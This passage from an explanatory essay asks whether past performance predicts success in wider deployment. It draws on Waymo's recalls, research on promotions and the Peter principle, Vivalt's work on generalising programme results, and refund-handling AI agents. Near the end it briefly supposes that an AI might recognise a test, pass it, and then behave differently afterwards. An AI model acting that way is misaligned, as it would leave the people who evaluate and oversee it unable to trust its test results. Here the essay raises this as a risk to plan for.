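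The problem came back, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere. Waymo had offered them in five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The recall covered all 4,488 of the company's vehicles. Waymo had not found a permanent solution by the end of November.

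None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury, so none would have appeared in a record of crashes. California acted on the near misses, which seems right when construction workers are standing in the closed lanes. The impressive crash statistics also gave no evidence about freeway safety, because Waymo's figures for human drivers exclude freeways.

Waymo also had trouble with school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools documented six. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

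Austin has the lowest injury rate of the five cities in the table, so cars with a low crash rate can still repeatedly make a dangerous mistake. The number of violations recorded elsewhere may depend on whether a school district was looking for them. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025, but the federal safety regulator found that most of the incidents happened after that. The regulator opened an investigation in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked.

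Both times, Waymo found a fault, changed the software and continued, and the fault reappeared. An owner who corrects an agent should therefore require a new track record on the specific situation that went wrong, because thousands of ordinary miles or refunds would be little evidence of how the agent handles it.

Predictions about Waymo can depend heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison. Suppose we want to predict whether Waymo could drive safely in a snowy city, given that none of the cities in its safety data has much snow. For a class with few members, a simple rule from the mathematician Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before calculating the success rate. If we count the snowy city as another new city, Waymo has succeeded in four out of four, and the rule gives 83%. If we count snow as a new kind of driving, the only past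 case is freeways, where Waymo failed, and the rule gives 33%. To choose between these numbers, we would need to know how snow affects the cars' sensors and braking.

### What promotions show

Anecdotes about famous machines can't show how often systems succeed when moved to wider use, but researchers have statistics on some human equivalents, such as promotion. Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, studied 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms, 1,553 of whom became managers. The Peter principle is the idea that organisations promote people who are good at their current job until they reach one they do badly.

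The World Economic Forum (2019) reports that someone who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15% more likely to be promoted in a given month. But among those who became managers, people who had sold twice as much improved their team's sales by 7.5% less.

Among people who are promoted, the better sellers can be the worse managers even if the two skills are unrelated in the workforce as a whole. This happens if a firm promotes top sellers who have little talent for management, but promotes mediocre sellers only if they would clearly be excellent managers. The pattern therefore doesn't show that selling well makes someone a bad manager. For this reason, Benson and colleagues also compared people who had only just qualified for promotion. The strong sellers in this group were worse managers too, which suggests that firms had lowered their standards for them.

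By one estimate, the average manager would have been 30% better if firms had chosen managers purely for their likely management ability. One useful sign of that ability was how many colleagues a worker had shared sales with, which was also part of the worker's record but was closer to what managers do.

The firms may still have been acting sensibly, because the hope of promotion encourages people to work hard. An AI agent processes refunds without that incentive, so its owner can ignore its overall score and look for the refunds most like the new work. If the new work is handling disputed charges, 50 refunds in which the customer and the courier gave conflicting accounts could be more informative than the other 2,950.

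### What social programmes show

Governments and charities face a similar question when a programme works in one place and they want to introduce it in another. The economist Eva Vivalt collected results from hundreds of studies of 20 types of development programme, such as cash payments to poor families and treatment for parasitic worms. *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020) measures how well the results of one study predict those of another on the same type of programme.

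For a typical combination of programme and outcome, the prediction had the right sign only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Predictions of an effect's size were typically off by about 2.5 times the predicted effect. If a programme raised school attendance by 4 percentage points in one trial, a forecast of 4 points for the next trial would typically be off by about 10 points.

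Some of that error is random noise in the trials, and many of these programmes have effects so small that a slight difference can change the sign. A refund agent's success rate is much easier to measure, so the figures are probably too pessimistic as a guide to AI agents. They still show that a single success can establish very little when local conditions matter.

Vivalt also found that programmes had smaller effects when governments ran them than when charities or researchers did. In a trial in Kenya, schools hired extra teachers on short contracts. Pupils' test scores rose when a charity managed the scheme but not when the government did, even though the design was the same. An AI agent might similarly do well when its vendor's best engineers run a trial and worse when an ordinary customer installs it.

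### Whether anyone could have checked beforehand

In each of the technical failures, the record left out something that somebody could have tested.

| Case | What the record left out | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | The new rocket's flight path | Simulate the planned flight with the real guidance unit |
| Therac-25 | Software errors that interlocks had made harmless | Find out why the older machine kept shutting down |
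| Watson for Oncology | Other hospitals' patients and treatments | Compare its advice with past decisions, one cancer at a time |
| Epic sepsis model | Other hospitals' patients, before doctors suspected sepsis | Run it on the hospital's old records |
| Waymo on freeways | Enough closed lanes and construction zones | Drive through many of them under supervision after each fix |

The right check is easy to identify after a failure. The Inquiry Board points out that reviews in a programme the size of Ariane 5 successfully deal with thousands of potential problems, and that this kind of software error is hard to spot. Advising engineers to look for the important difference doesn't help them much when they have a thousand to consider.

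But most of the checks in the table involve running the old system on realistic inputs from the new setting before it can do any harm, so nobody has to guess which difference matters. A simulated flight would have exposed the fault in Ariane's software even if nobody had thought about the variable involved. Wong and colleagues didn't need a theory of why the sepsis model might fail in Michigan to test it there. After the Ariane accident, ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* called for complete simulations before every mission, with realistic data and as much real equipment as possible.

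The refund agent's owner can do this with old disputes. It is harder when a system gets a new power, because there may be no old cases. Rare situations are a problem too. Waymo had cars on the road for months before some of its difficulties became clear, and a short trial would not have included many freeway lane closures unless somebody had arranged them.

### How much the cases can tell us

The cases in the table are a biased sample, because people write more about failures than successes. Suppose organisations widen the use of 1,000 systems and 5% of these expansions fail. If half the failures become well known but only 1% of the successes do, we will hear of 25 failures and about ten successes. More than 70% of the well-known cases will be failures, even though 95% of the expansions worked.

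Nobody knows how often systems succeed when they are moved to wider use, because engineers reuse software constantly and it usually attracts no attention when it works. Even Ariane 5 became reliable, with only two complete failures in 117 flights before it retired in 2023. The cases can help an owner work out what to check, but they can't provide the success rate that reference-class forecasting needs. The studies of promotions and social programmes do have proper counts, but they are about people and policies rather than software.

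None of these machines could have deliberately behaved well to gain wider use. Ariane's software would have failed whether or not anyone was watching, so a realistic test would have revealed the problem. An AI that recognises a test, however, might pass it and behave differently afterwards.

The salespeople are the only group here who could act strategically, and they knew what their firms rewarded. Collaboration predicts good management, but Benson and colleagues suggest that firms may not promote people for it because workers could then share credit with colleagues who had not really helped. A measure that predicts good performance when nobody is trying to score well on it may stop doing so once firms use it to decide promotions. A firm that promotes the wrong salesperson can usually reverse the decision.
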